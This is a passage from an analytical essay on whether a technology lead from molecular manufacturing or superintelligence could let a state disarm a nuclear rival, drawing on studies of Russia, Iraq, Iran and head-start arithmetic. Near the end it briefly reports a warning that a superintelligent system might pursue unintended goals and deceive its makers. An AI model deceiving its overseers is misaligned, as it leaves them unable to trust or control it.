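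The Berlin study is the best historical evidence that even a huge lead may not persuade a leader to attack. The Soviet Union had very few missiles, but the likely losses were still unacceptable. Kaysen's reasoning shows how such restraint could fail, though. He wrote that the choice might be between his raid and the full war plan, rather than between attacking and not attacking. A leader who believes that nuclear war is coming anyway needs much less confidence that a first strike will succeed before ordering one.

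### Lieber and Press's model of a strike on Russia

According to Lieber and Press (2016), the American and Soviet arsenals were so large and varied by the mid-1960s that a disarming strike was impossible. In 2006 they had argued that such a strike was becoming possible again, because American weapons were more accurate and the Russian force had decayed. Russia had 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. The remaining nine made about two patrols a year between them, compared with 60 Soviet patrols in 1990, so most of the time all of them were in port. Russia's mobile missiles also rarely left their bases, and its warning radars had gaps.

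Lieber and Press modeled a surprise American attack on Russia with standard unclassified formulas. They assumed that Russian forces were at peacetime readiness and Russian leaders had virtually no warning. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. It still succeeded if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, if only 70 per cent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder.

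Lieber and Press considered China even more vulnerable. It had 18 intercontinental missiles, all in fixed positions, and needed about two hours to fuel them. They thought the United States could already disarm China and would probably be able to do so for at least another decade.

They did not claim that a real attack would certainly work. The longer academic version, *The End of MAD?* (2006), also says that a strike on Russian forces already on alert would probably fail. The model's three variations all concern how well weapons perform, and Russia does not get enough warning to fire in any of them.

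In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), a set of replies, James Wirtz objects that the assumptions decide the outcome before the calculation starts. If Russia cannot fire back, he says, the result is no different from attacking a country with no nuclear weapons. He also thinks the United States would rarely have both the opportunity and the motive for a surprise attack. In quiet times it would have no good reason to run the risk. In a crisis it might have a reason, but Russia would probably have sent submarines to sea and dispersed some launchers.

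Wirtz points out that a first strike can leave the attacker vulnerable to other nuclear powers, a risk that most writing on first strikes ignores. The modelled attack uses 2,890 weapons, nearly the whole American strategic arsenal at the time, against 799 targets. Afterwards the United States might have had fewer usable weapons than Britain, France or China, and those countries could have threatened it while it rebuilt. A country with a technology lead and several nuclear rivals therefore has to save weapons for the rivals it doesn't attack, or disarm them all at once.

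The other two replies deal with politics. Tom Sauer argues that a single accurate weapon that the attacker cannot destroy is enough to deter, and that Russia and China would not try hard to catch up because neither feared an American attack. Jeffrey Lantis points out that nuclear superiority had not stopped North Korea or Iran from pursuing nuclear programmes.

Lieber and Press answered that none of the three had disputed their finding that the United States could disarm Russia. Russian commentators did dispute it. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reports that they called the article illogical, methodologically doubtful and irresponsible, and speculated about why it was published. The Russian government seems to have taken the underlying worry seriously. President Putin promised more defence spending to check American superiority, and his defence minister suggested leaving a treaty that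 banned intermediate-range missiles.

Events since then have gone against Sauer's prediction. China has not settled for its small force of 2006, and has gone from 18 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles to 475, though fear of American weapons may not be the only reason. Lieber and Press were too pessimistic about Russia's arsenal. They thought Russia might have as few as 150 intercontinental missiles by 2010, but it still has 324 launchers for them.

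Changes in American forces have made the modelled attack easier in some ways and harder in others. The navy has finished fitting its most numerous submarine warhead with a new fuse, which Lieber and Press had singled out as a sign that the United States wanted to be able to destroy silos. But the United States now deploys about 1,770 warheads, roughly 60 per cent of the 2,890 in the modelled attack. Better accuracy may have reduced the number it would need. If it still needed that many, it would first have to load stored warheads onto missiles and bombers, and Russia might notice.

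The model was useful as a warning that a great power can let its deterrent decay. Russia and China both had years to respond, and they needed no technological breakthrough to do so. A rival facing much faster progress might not have that much time.

### Iraq in 1991

A technology lead has sometimes been overwhelming against opponents without nuclear weapons. In 1991 a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait after six weeks of bombing and four days of ground fighting, and lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Aschenbrenner uses this war as his example of a decisive lead.

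Stephen Biddle, an American defence analyst, argues in a 1996 article in *International Security* that technology alone cannot explain the coalition's low losses, because some coalition units with much older equipment also lost very few people. He credits a combination of advanced weapons and serious Iraqi mistakes. Iraqi units often failed to dig their tanks in properly or to post troops in front to warn of an attack. Biddle tested this explanation with computer simulations of one tank battle. When he removed the Iraqi mistakes but left the American technology unchanged, American losses rose sharply.

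His argument suggests that a lead is worth most against an opponent whose mistakes the new weapons can exploit. Russia and China have spent decades protecting their nuclear forces against a more capable enemy, so they have probably removed many obvious weaknesses. They may have other weaknesses that only an actual attack would reveal, as the Soviet Union did with its noisy submarines.

The search for Iraq's mobile missile launchers in the same war went much worse. Iraq fired nearly 90 Scud missiles, mainly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Coalition aircraft flew well over 1,000 sorties against the launchers, and their crews reported destroying about 80. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, an official American study published in 1993, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Many of the reported kills seem to have been decoys or ordinary trucks. Crews saw 42 launches but located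 the launcher well enough to attack it only eight times.

Iraq fired far fewer missiles after the first ten days, probably because the search forced its crews to spend more time hiding. That reduction was a real benefit against conventional missiles, but a nuclear-armed rival might need to fire only a few.

Sensors have improved enormously since 1991, so the Scud hunt is a poor guide to what an attacker could find today. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writes that AI, combined with drones, satellites and hacked phones, can now track moving targets that nobody could follow reliably until recently. He also thinks that no technical advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find a way round it. The Scud hunt still shows the risk of trusting an attacker's own count of what it has destroyed.

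### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The two campaigns against Iran are a more recent test. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran by surprise and killed about 30 senior commanders, including the head of the armed forces and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, who control Iran's missiles. Iran still fired a large missile salvo that evening. Over the next 12 days it launched more than 500 ballistic missiles, more than 30 of which hit populated areas in Israel.

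The Israeli military said it had destroyed about 200 missile launchers, roughly half of Iran's total. That is a much better result than the coalition achieved in 1991, and Iranian fire fell steeply as the campaign went on. But the figure is the attacker's own, and even an honest count can include launchers that are only temporarily out of action. If a tunnel entrance collapses, for example, the crew may be able to dig out the launcher trapped inside.

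The joint American and Israeli campaign of 2026 killed even more of Iran's leadership. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that it killed the supreme leader, much of the security cabinet and many Revolutionary Guard commanders, and severely damaged Iran's ability to make missiles. The article credits AI with much of the targeting. Iranian units kept firing. Destroying factories limits how long a country can fight, but it doesn't remove the missiles troops already have, which are the ones that matter in a first strike.

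### What carries over to a nuclear-armed peer

A success rate high enough to win a conventional war would be disastrous in a nuclear one, because the surviving weapons could be used to retaliate. If an attacker destroyed half of China's 132 mobile launchers, 66 would be left, in addition to its silos and submarines. Destroying 95 per cent of the launchers would still leave six or seven.

The difference in time matters at least as much. Israel and the United States could hunt Iran's launchers for days, and a launcher that fires gives away its position. An attacker would have to destroy a nuclear rival's launchers before any of them fired. It would also have to do this deep inside a country with strong air defences, whereas Israeli and American aircraft flew over much of Iran with little opposition.

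A nuclear attacker could destroy launchers with less precise information than the attackers in these wars needed, because a nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher from kilometres away, while a conventional bomb has to land very close to it. But the nuclear attacker would also have to find missile submarines, which Iraq and Iran did not have.

The deaths of Iran's leaders show that missile units can keep fighting after an attack on command, but the same may not be true of nuclear forces. Iranian crews needed no special codes to fire conventional missiles, while most nuclear powers make it hard to launch without orders. A surprise attack on the leadership might therefore delay nuclear retaliation for longer, unless the state had already arranged for others to take over, as Britain and the Soviet Union did.

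AI targeting has not yet shown the accuracy that a disarming strike would require. The New Republic reports that one system sold to the US Air Force made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78 per cent success rate can be very useful to an analyst, but it is far below what a leader would need before starting a nuclear war.

The Iranian campaigns are most informative about willingness to attack. The United States bombed Iran in both years, when it expected retaliation that it could bear. That counts against Kroenig's use of American restraint towards great-power rivals after the Cold War as evidence of how the United States would use a lead. American leaders in the late 1940s may have been sincere about never striking first, but that ideal did not stop their successors. Kennedy's caution in 1961 is therefore better evidence that fear of retaliation can restrain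 a president than of how a president would act without that fear.

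## When molecular nanotechnology would change the balance

The United States had only about 170 nuclear weapons when its monopoly ended in 1949, because it could not make them quickly. Molecular manufacturing would remove that limit if it worked, because its machines could copy themselves. A state that had it might turn a small technical lead into a huge stock of weapons before a rival could respond. Writers have argued since the 1980s that this would upset nuclear deterrence.

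### Two meanings of nanotechnology

Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology does not involve machines that copy themselves. Kosal (2014), in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, lists sunscreens, clothes, paints and solar cells among the products that already contain engineered nanoparticles. Such materials can make a coating tougher or a sensor more sensitive, but ordinary factories still have to build the weapon, so the materials do little to change how fast a state can arm. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* uses "atomically precise manufacturing" only for the programmable production of objects large enough to see. This definition excludes carbon nanotubes and the microscopes that can move single atoms.

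The strategic claims concern the more ambitious technology, molecular nanotechnology. Vandermolen (2006) describes how it would work in three steps in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*. A tiny machine called a fabricator would pick up a chosen molecule and attach it to a growing object at a chosen spot. One fabricator would need thousands of years to make anything visible, so it would first build more fabricators, which would build still more. Together they would make tiny parts and join them into larger and larger ones. If the parts double in size at each stage, about 30 stages lead from a few atoms to an object a metre across.

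Early designs for molecular nanotechnology used free-floating "assemblers" that copied themselves unaided, which led to fears that runaway machines would consume all life on Earth. In the later design that Vandermolen prefers, the fabricators depend on an outside system for materials and instructions. This makes accidents less likely but matters little for an arms race, as long as the factory can build another factory.

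### Drexler on the leading state

Eric Drexler, who popularized the word "nanotechnology", argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that a technology lead could be decisive. In the past, he wrote, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but with fast self-copying machines or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He expected the leading power to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage before any long arms race could begin. If that power doubted it would win such a race, he thought it would probably use its advantage to stop anyone from catching up.

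In Drexler's argument, the speed of design matters as well as the speed of production. If an automated system did engineering a million times faster than people, it could do a million years' worth in one year. Drexler wanted the leader to use that year to develop defences he called active shields, which would find and destroy hostile machines much as an immune system destroys germs.

He was much more cautious about the period before the leader had these powers. He thought the Soviet leadership would learn of any large American project and might attack while it still could, which is the problem of preventive war. He also did not think the United States could safely suppress research elsewhere by force, since it would have to conquer hostile nuclear-armed countries. He suggested that the democracies develop the technology jointly with the Soviet bloc, so that neither side fell behind.

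The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, published an imagined scenario in which Japan makes the breakthrough. Europe soon follows, and an American project succeeds a year later. Secrecy barely slows the spread of the basic method. Strategists on all sides keep finding new ways for a technologically superior power to strike first safely, while defences "seem possible in principle, but not in time". Even a leak-proof missile shield looks practical to a power that can build military equipment a thousand times more cheaply than its rivals. The scenario shows what advocates of the technology feared, but it describes none of the safe attacks, so readers cannot check whether they would work.

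These strategic claims also have weaker support than the engineering ones. In notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler said that *Engines* was written to a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems*, his later technical book. *Nanosystems* argued only that a narrower range of manufacturing systems was possible in principle.

### Gubrud on rivals of equal strength

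The physicist Mark Gubrud doubted that any state would gain such a large lead. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper, he argued that being early would be very expensive and would gain a state at most a few years, because the necessary industries would develop in several countries at once. He agreed that a sufficiently advanced state could disarm its rivals. But he thought nuclear weapons would deter attack until the new machines were highly refined, and that democratic leaders might not dare to attack even then.

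He was more worried about two states at roughly the same level. A self-copying machine might reproduce in as little as 15 minutes, so a state that started its military build-up one generation late would have about half as much hardware as its rival. An hour's delay would put it behind by 16 to 1. Each government would fear that the other had already started, and neither could safely wait for proof. A state with fewer natural resources would have a particular reason to begin early and in secret.

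The build-up would bring a second danger in places that both sides can enter, such as the open ocean and space, because the opposing forces would get closer together as they multiplied. Putting eight times as many machines in the same volume of sea would halve the average distance between neighbours, so each weapon would reach its target sooner. A side that attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the other's force before a warning could help. Gubrud concluded that no stable armed peace would be possible between states with this technology.

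Gubrud's reasoning about forces in contact is sound if such forces exist, but a successful surprise attack at sea or in orbit would not destroy the nuclear weapons on the victim's own territory. He accepts that these weapons ought to deter the attack, but doubts that commanders would stay calm enough in such a crisis for deterrence to work.

*War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2005) adds an economic argument. Treder, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank, thinks mutual assured destruction and trade have prevented a third world war. Countries that could make whatever they needed from local materials would have less reason to stay on good terms. They could also stockpile powerful weapons cheaply, and their rivals would find those weapons harder to track than nuclear programmes, which need large industrial sites. Treder allows that uncertainty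 about a rival's strength might make governments more careful, but it might also tempt them to strike first.

The argument about trade is the weaker of the two, because the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war while trading very little. Trade may do more to restrain the United States and China, whose economies depend on each other much more.

Drexler and Gubrud disagree about whether inspections could help. Drexler thought them nearly useless, because dangerous machines would be microscopic and progress towards them would come in small steps. Gubrud replied, in effect, that an arms build-up is much easier to see than a laboratory. States could promise not to mass-produce weapons or prepare facilities to do so, and let others monitor their territory. But if a build-up takes only a day or two, inspectors can confirm only that it has not started yet.

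### The arithmetic of a head start

How much a head start is worth depends on how many times production doubles during it. If two states follow the same path, the leader's advantage is

2^(head start ÷ doubling time).

| Doubling time | Advantage from a six-month head start | Advantage from a two-year head start | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 20 years |
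| 1 year | 1.4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 10 years |
| 3 months | 4 to 1 | 256 to 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1 month | 64 to 1 | about 17 million to 1 | 10 months |

An economy that grows by 10 per cent a year doubles in about seven years, so a six-month lead in an ordinary arms race is an advantage of only about 5 per cent.

Both states will eventually run too short of energy or materials to keep doubling their capacity, and the ratio between their capacities will then shrink. Suppose that capacity doubles monthly, the rival starts six months late, and each side can grow to 4,096 times its starting capacity.

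| Months since the leader began | Leader's capacity | Rival's capacity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 64 to 1 |
| 15 | 4,096 | 512 | 8 to 1 |
| 18 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 to 1 |

The rival reaches the limit six months after the leader because it started six months later. Faster doubling would make the gap much wider, but the rival would still catch up six months after the leader stopped growing. If the leader had a one-day head start and machines that doubled every 15 minutes, it would have a nearly complete monopoly for about a day.

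Weapons already built make the advantage last longer. If the leader devoted all its capacity to weapons in month 12 and the rival did the same in month 18, the leader would still have twice as many weapons in month 24 and 1.5 times as many in month 30. The leader could also try to raise its own limit by taking resources in the oceans or in space, or attack during the gap to keep its rival from reaching the limit.

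Gubrud points out that any fully automated industry could in principle copy itself without new chemistry, because robots can build the mines, power stations and factories that make more robots. He thinks that the number of people available, rather than materials or technology, has limited military production until now. But he expects a robot-built industry to double much more slowly than molecular machines would. If it doubled once a year, a state would need a six-year head start for a 64 to 1 advantage. A rival would have years to notice, copy the factories or build more submarines, so the competition would look more like a very fast version of an ordinary arms race.

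### What 64 to 1 achieves against hidden weapons

A rival with one sixty-fourth of the leader's output would almost certainly lose a conventional war, but it could deter a first strike with only a few nuclear weapons that the leader cannot find or stop.

A larger search force would be more likely to find the missile submarines. If 640 attack submarines instead of ten carried out Stefanick's hypothetical search, the chance of finding all five missile submarines would be about 11 per cent after a day and more than 99 per cent after a week. But the rival would see hundreds of attack submarines arriving and would have several days to decide whether to fire.

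Very cheap sensors might make the search unnecessary. A magnetic sensor that detects a submarine from 1 km away covers about 3 square km, so roughly a million of them could watch the 3 million square km in which Stefanick thinks China's or Russia's boats patrol. Gubrud believes that once such a build-up was complete, nothing as large as a missile submarine could hide in waters that a navy could not keep clear of sensors. But Russia and China could hunt for the sensors in their home waters. Molecular manufacturing would solve the problem of making enough sensors, though it would not necessarily solve the problems of powering them, signalling underwater and dealing with decoys.

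Missile defence gains more clearly. If both sides spend the same share of their output, a state that produces 64 times as much as its rival can spend up to 64 times as much on stopping each missile as the rival spends on building it. At the cost ratio of 144 to one that the American Physical Society's figures imply for orbiting interceptors, that would not be enough to stop an intact arsenal, but it would be ample after a first strike that cut the ratio to about seven to one.

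Gubrud also describes insect-sized devices that could secretly enter a country and disable its weapons at a prearranged time. These would depend more on a lead in design than on quantity. Like malware hidden in a command network, they would be hard to test, and a rival that found them might expect a disarming strike at any moment.

He expects civil defence to improve as well. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days. The leader would then lose less if a strike failed, so it would need less confidence of success before attacking. But shelters would not protect cities, and suddenly moving citizens underground would alarm any rival that could still attack.

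A defender with even modest molecular manufacturing could use it to dig tunnels, scatter its launchers and surround each one with hundreds of decoys. With a 64-to-1 advantage, the leader could afford to attack every decoy only if each attack cost less than 64 times as much as the decoy. An attack may stay under that limit against a dummy truck in the open but exceed it against one deep inside a mountain.

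A rival without the technology could build more warheads. Gubrud estimates that any of the larger nuclear powers could build tens of thousands by conventional means within about ten years. If an attacker's defences stopped 90 per cent of the warheads that survived its first strike, the strike would have to destroy each of 10,000 warheads with about 99.995 per cent reliability to give a 95 per cent chance that none arrived. Against China's present stockpile, the required reliability is 99.92 per cent. But a ten-year build-up would be too slow to counter a six-month head start, so the rival would have to begin long before the leader's machines worked.

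Gubrud imagines molecular manufacturing expanding nuclear arsenals to millions of weapons. Machines that rearrange atoms cannot turn one element into another, so they could not make plutonium or enriched uranium directly. They could speed up the mining and construction that nuclear programmes need, but a state short of these materials would probably expand its nuclear arsenal more slowly than its conventional forces.

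### Can anyone build it?

The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. He said that controlling a reaction would take more tiny manipulators than could fit around one atom, and that an atom would stick to the manipulator carrying it. These objections became known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would bring a reactive molecule to the right spot and let ordinary chemical bonding do the rest, much as enzymes guide reactions in living cells. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which greatly limits what they can build.

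Vandermolen makes the related point, in Drexler's favour, that trees already use molecular machinery to turn soil, water and sunlight into timber. Life proves that molecular machines can copy themselves, but it is much weaker evidence that similar machines could build missiles or sensors, because living things make a narrow range of materials and a forest takes decades to grow.

Recent experiments give Drexler's side its best evidence so far on sticky fingers. In late 2025, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) introduced a new technique from a team at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, whose members include the long-time advocates Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. In May 2026 the company reported using the technique to build with carbon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated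 Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). Molecules lying on a surface served as the tools, and each transferred a pair of carbon atoms to a prepared site on a silicon crystal at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. The team placed pairs singly and in patterns, and joined several pairs step by step into short chains.

The website Future Timeline (2026) explains that the tool avoids the problem of letting go because the carbon pair is part of the tool's structure. The pair bonds to the silicon, and its link to the tool breaks when the tool pulls away. Another paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), reports that the method can also remove atoms, and calls this kind of control a prerequisite for "eventual, atomically precise manufactured products".

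These experiments show that one kind of tool can form a bond at a chosen spot and release its cargo, but they are still very far from manufacturing. A gram of carbon contains about 50 billion trillion atoms, so a single tool placing one pair of atoms every second would need about 800 trillion years to assemble it. Making a gram a day would require roughly 290 quadrillion such tools, which is why the proposal depends on machines that copy themselves. Reaching that number from a single machine would take about 58 doublings.

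Errors would have to become rare too. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) gives a cube 10 nanometres across as an example of what a machine might build fairly quickly. A diamond cube of that size contains about 176,000 atoms, so a machine placing two atoms at a time would need about 88,000 placements. If 99.9 per cent of placements succeeded and the machine could not correct the rest, each cube would have about 88 faults. At 99.999 per cent, about two cubes in five would have no faults.

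The *Roadmap* forecasts progress in stages, starting with laboratory-sized instruments, then assemblers built with microchip manufacturing methods, then smaller assemblers, and eventually huge numbers of nanoscale machines built by earlier machines. The Ottawa work belongs to the first stage.

Kosal found in 2014 that the promised new class of nanotechnology weapons "remains to be realized". Admiral David Jeremiah is one source she cites for the claim that such weapons could upset the balance of power more than nuclear weapons. Gubrud thought the technology might arrive in the first few decades of this century, so Kosal's finding is a good reason to distrust confident dates. Her finding does not show that the technology is impossible, and AI-accelerated research could shorten the remaining work.

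### Where the threshold lies

Molecular manufacturing would begin to threaten a major nuclear power's deterrent only if it met three conditions together.

Self-replication has to be nearly complete. A factory that makes 99 per cent of its own parts can still grow only as fast as its supply of the other 1 per cent. If its control chips came from ordinary plants whose output doubled every two years, the factory would soon be doubling only every two years too. The convincing sign would be a machine that built a working copy of itself, including its tools and controls, from simple chemicals.

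The machines would also have to make many kinds of products. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's own warning that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". A machine that made only strong carbon parts would improve aircraft and armour, but a disarming strike would need sensors, engines and computers, produced in the same rapidly growing quantities.

Finally, production has to double faster than the rival can respond. Russia could load stored warheads onto its bombers within days, but building new silos would take years. Suppose a rival needs three months to notice a build-up and protect its forces. In that time, the leader's capacity would grow by about 19 per cent if it doubled every year, and about 8,000-fold if it doubled every week.

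The early stages of this technology are visible because researchers publish their results. A government that had a self-copying factory would have strong reasons to hide the factory's doubling time, and its rivals would have to decide how to respond without knowing that number, even though it would matter most to their decision.

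## When superintelligence would change the balance

Superintelligence could shorten the time between an idea and a working weapon, leaving a rival less time to respond. Molecular machines would similarly speed up production, but nobody yet knows how to build them, whereas AI is already improving quickly. The disputes over submarines, interceptors and launch orders all depend partly on whether the leader can field a new capability before the rival notices and counters it.

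### How long a window stays open

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome will probably depend on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage, compared with how fast a threatened state adapts. If the state adapts too slowly, a window of vulnerability opens. Its length is

time to notice + time to counter − time to field.

The time to field and the time to notice both run from the day the leader starts work. The time to counter runs from the day the rival notices. If the result is zero or less, no window opens. The two cases below use invented numbers.

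| Illustration | Leader's time to field | Rival notices | Rival's time to counter | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible network of satellites or interceptors | 36 months | in month 6 | 18 months | None |
| Better processing of intelligence the leader already holds | 3 months | in month 12 | 12 months | 21 months |

The network takes so long to build that the rival has a countermeasure ready a year before the network works. The leader uses the improved processing for nine months before the rival notices, and the rival then needs another year to counter it.

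Modest changes in these times can reverse the result. If AI halved the time needed to build the network, a six-month window would open, but it would close again if the rival's own AI then cut its response time from 18 months to 12.

Slow countermeasures are the greater danger. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If a rival could counter the improved processing only by building a new submarine over 11 years, the window would last almost 12 years. Decoys and dispersal are valuable partly because a state can have them within months.

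A first strike could still fail while the window is open, because the leader may need several new capabilities at once. A rival cannot close the window just by acquiring the same AI, because both states' launchers would then be vulnerable.

### Better use of existing data

AI well short of superintelligence could help a state learn much more from intelligence it already has. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software that examined all of them could narrow down where each mobile launcher might be, so an attacker would need fewer weapons to destroy it. Such software may not be difficult to train, since China parades its launchers through Beijing and pictures of them are public.

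The rival would see the same satellites overhead as before, but it might learn of the change from a spy or discover the danger by trying similar software on its own forces. If its AI was seven months behind and the rival needed another three months to apply it, the rival would notice the danger in month 10 instead of month 12. That would shorten the window only from 21 months to 19. Being close behind in AI therefore helps a rival less than having quick countermeasures ready.

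Better processing of sensor data is the most likely of these changes to create a temporary first-strike advantage that nobody outside the leading state knows about. But it cannot intercept a missile or find a submarine that no sensor has recorded, so on its own it would mainly threaten countries that rely on a few mobile launchers.

The effect of superintelligence on stability depends on what worried governments do in advance. Horowitz's article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear systems. A government that suspected a rival's hidden progress might disperse its launchers, or take the greater risk of automating its warning system or loosening control over launches.

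### AI-run weapons research

Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expect AI to change the economics of research. They imagine half a dozen mathematicians looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which could be used to break codes. One promising idea might cost $1 million. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each AI idea would cost 30 cents and be worth trying even if it were three million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea.

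This works only when ideas are easy to test. A computer can quickly test a new factoring method, for example. Generous and colleagues put new ways of identifying undersea vehicles in the same category, which seems too optimistic. Old sonar recordings could help eliminate bad ideas, but only long trials at sea would show whether a method could follow several quiet submarines at once.

AI has already put some sciences decades ahead of their earlier trend. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predicted structures for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. Generous and colleagues estimate that, at that rate, predictions would not have matched those of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. They also cite an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. Both systems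 learned from large collections of reliable data, and no state has comparable data on attacks against its rival's nuclear forces.

A rival could see the leader's data centres but not what the AI inside them was working on. It might detect tests of a new missile, but it probably wouldn't detect a new algorithm. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but this did little to reassure them because any country that made one would try to keep it secret.

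They worry most that science will outpace defence planning. Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. If AI kept finding new weaknesses in the existing deterrent, the United States might never be able to modify it fast enough to keep up. They would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

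Preparing in advance would help a great deal, but a state would have to deploy some of these options before it saw a threat. In the illustration of improved processing, even an instant response would leave a nine-month window, because the rival does not notice until month 12.

AI-run research might also let an attacker escape retaliation without disarming the victim. Generous and colleagues warn that some new weapons, such as sophisticated cyber attacks, could be very hard to trace. The victim would still have its nuclear forces but would not know for certain whom to punish. Great powers have few rivals capable of such an attack, so the victim would probably suspect the right one, but its leaders might still hesitate to start a nuclear war on suspicion.

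### AI-run industry

If AI and robots ran factories, the leader could turn a new design into thousands of sensors or interceptors without first training a workforce. If the robots also built more robots, output would grow even faster, though not as fast as it could with molecular machines. Pimpale's plan for 100,000 orbiting interceptors would probably need manufacturing close to this.

The country with the best AI models might not be the first to reach this threshold. China still installs more industrial robots than the United States, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index (Fortune, 2026). Pimpale thinks a longer race would favour China because of its industrial capacity. If China received the necessary AI seven months after the United States, but could build a satellite network in 24 months while the United States needed 36, it would finish in month 31, five months before the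 Americans.

Winter-Levy expects rivals to notice an industrial build-up. This warning gives a rival time to protect its forces, so the leader is less likely to get a chance to carry out a successful first strike. It also gives a frightened rival time to consider sabotage or a preventive attack. AI-run industry could therefore be more likely than better data processing to cause a war before the leader was ready to strike.

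### Discoveries nobody can now specify

Superintelligence might defeat a deterrent in ways that no human has thought of. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas who wonder how humans might defeat them and can imagine a stronger gorilla but not a rifle.

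Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but this is no reason to think any particular discovery is likely. Unknown discoveries could also help the defender, for instance with new ways to hide weapons or communicate with submarines.

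Once someone specifies a discovery, others can check it against known physics. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that advanced AI might detect neutrinos, which are subatomic particles, from missile exhausts. But missile engines burn chemical fuel, which does not produce neutrinos. A submarine's nuclear reactor does produce them, but almost all would pass through any detector. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's argument that some of the problems facing an attacker may be beyond the computing power of even extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is less sure.

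A rival could not watch for a weapon it could not imagine, so its best protection would be varied forces that were unlikely to share one weakness. If the leader's own scientists could not understand the discovery behind the weapon, its government would have to trust the AI's account of what the weapon would do.

That trust might be misplaced. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligent system might pursue goals its makers never intended and deceive them about it. A state could then defeat its rival's deterrent and still not be in control afterwards. Leaders who understood this would have less reason to want the advantage, although they might not discover the deception until it was too late.

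### Why a lead of months might be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but describe the argument for it. According to that argument, AI would automate most work, and large groups of AI systems would speed up science and economic growth. The resulting economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority. If AI also sped up AI research, each improvement would help produce the next, so AI that gave a decisive advantage might arrive soon after AI that could do AI research.

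Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

If technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress. Technology would have to advance about 34 to 51 times as fast as normal for a seven-month lead to equal the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison.

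*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models the argument for speed. In a nuclear standoff, the model reproduces the familiar result that the threat of retaliation discourages a first strike unless success is very likely or the prize is very large. The paper argues that no such restraint applies in the race to AGI, because the first state to obtain it would dominate completely and face no second strike.

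The model therefore assumes what needs proving. A rival's submarines would still be at sea when the leader's AGI began work, and the leader would have to neutralize them. A report quoted in the Modern War Institute essay compares sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs, but the Aztecs could not have destroyed Spanish cities in retaliation.

Some evidence suggests that the feedback has begun. Rendall and colleagues say that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, which they see as arguably an early stage of the process. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps an index that combines many tests of AI models. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points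 a year.

But the 14-point trend is a straight line. If AI were already speeding up its own development dramatically, the line would probably curve upwards. This evidence is not conclusive, because a point on the index does not represent a fixed amount of ability. Ten more points might make a much greater difference to a model that can already do useful research. So far, the rate of progress on the index has risen once, with no sign of an intelligence explosion.

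### What slows the leader down

Faster thinking speeds up only part of a weapons project. Pimpale applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow steps limit the speed of the whole. Even infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments and report the results. To make a project ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate 90 per cent of the time it takes, including time spent on building and testing.

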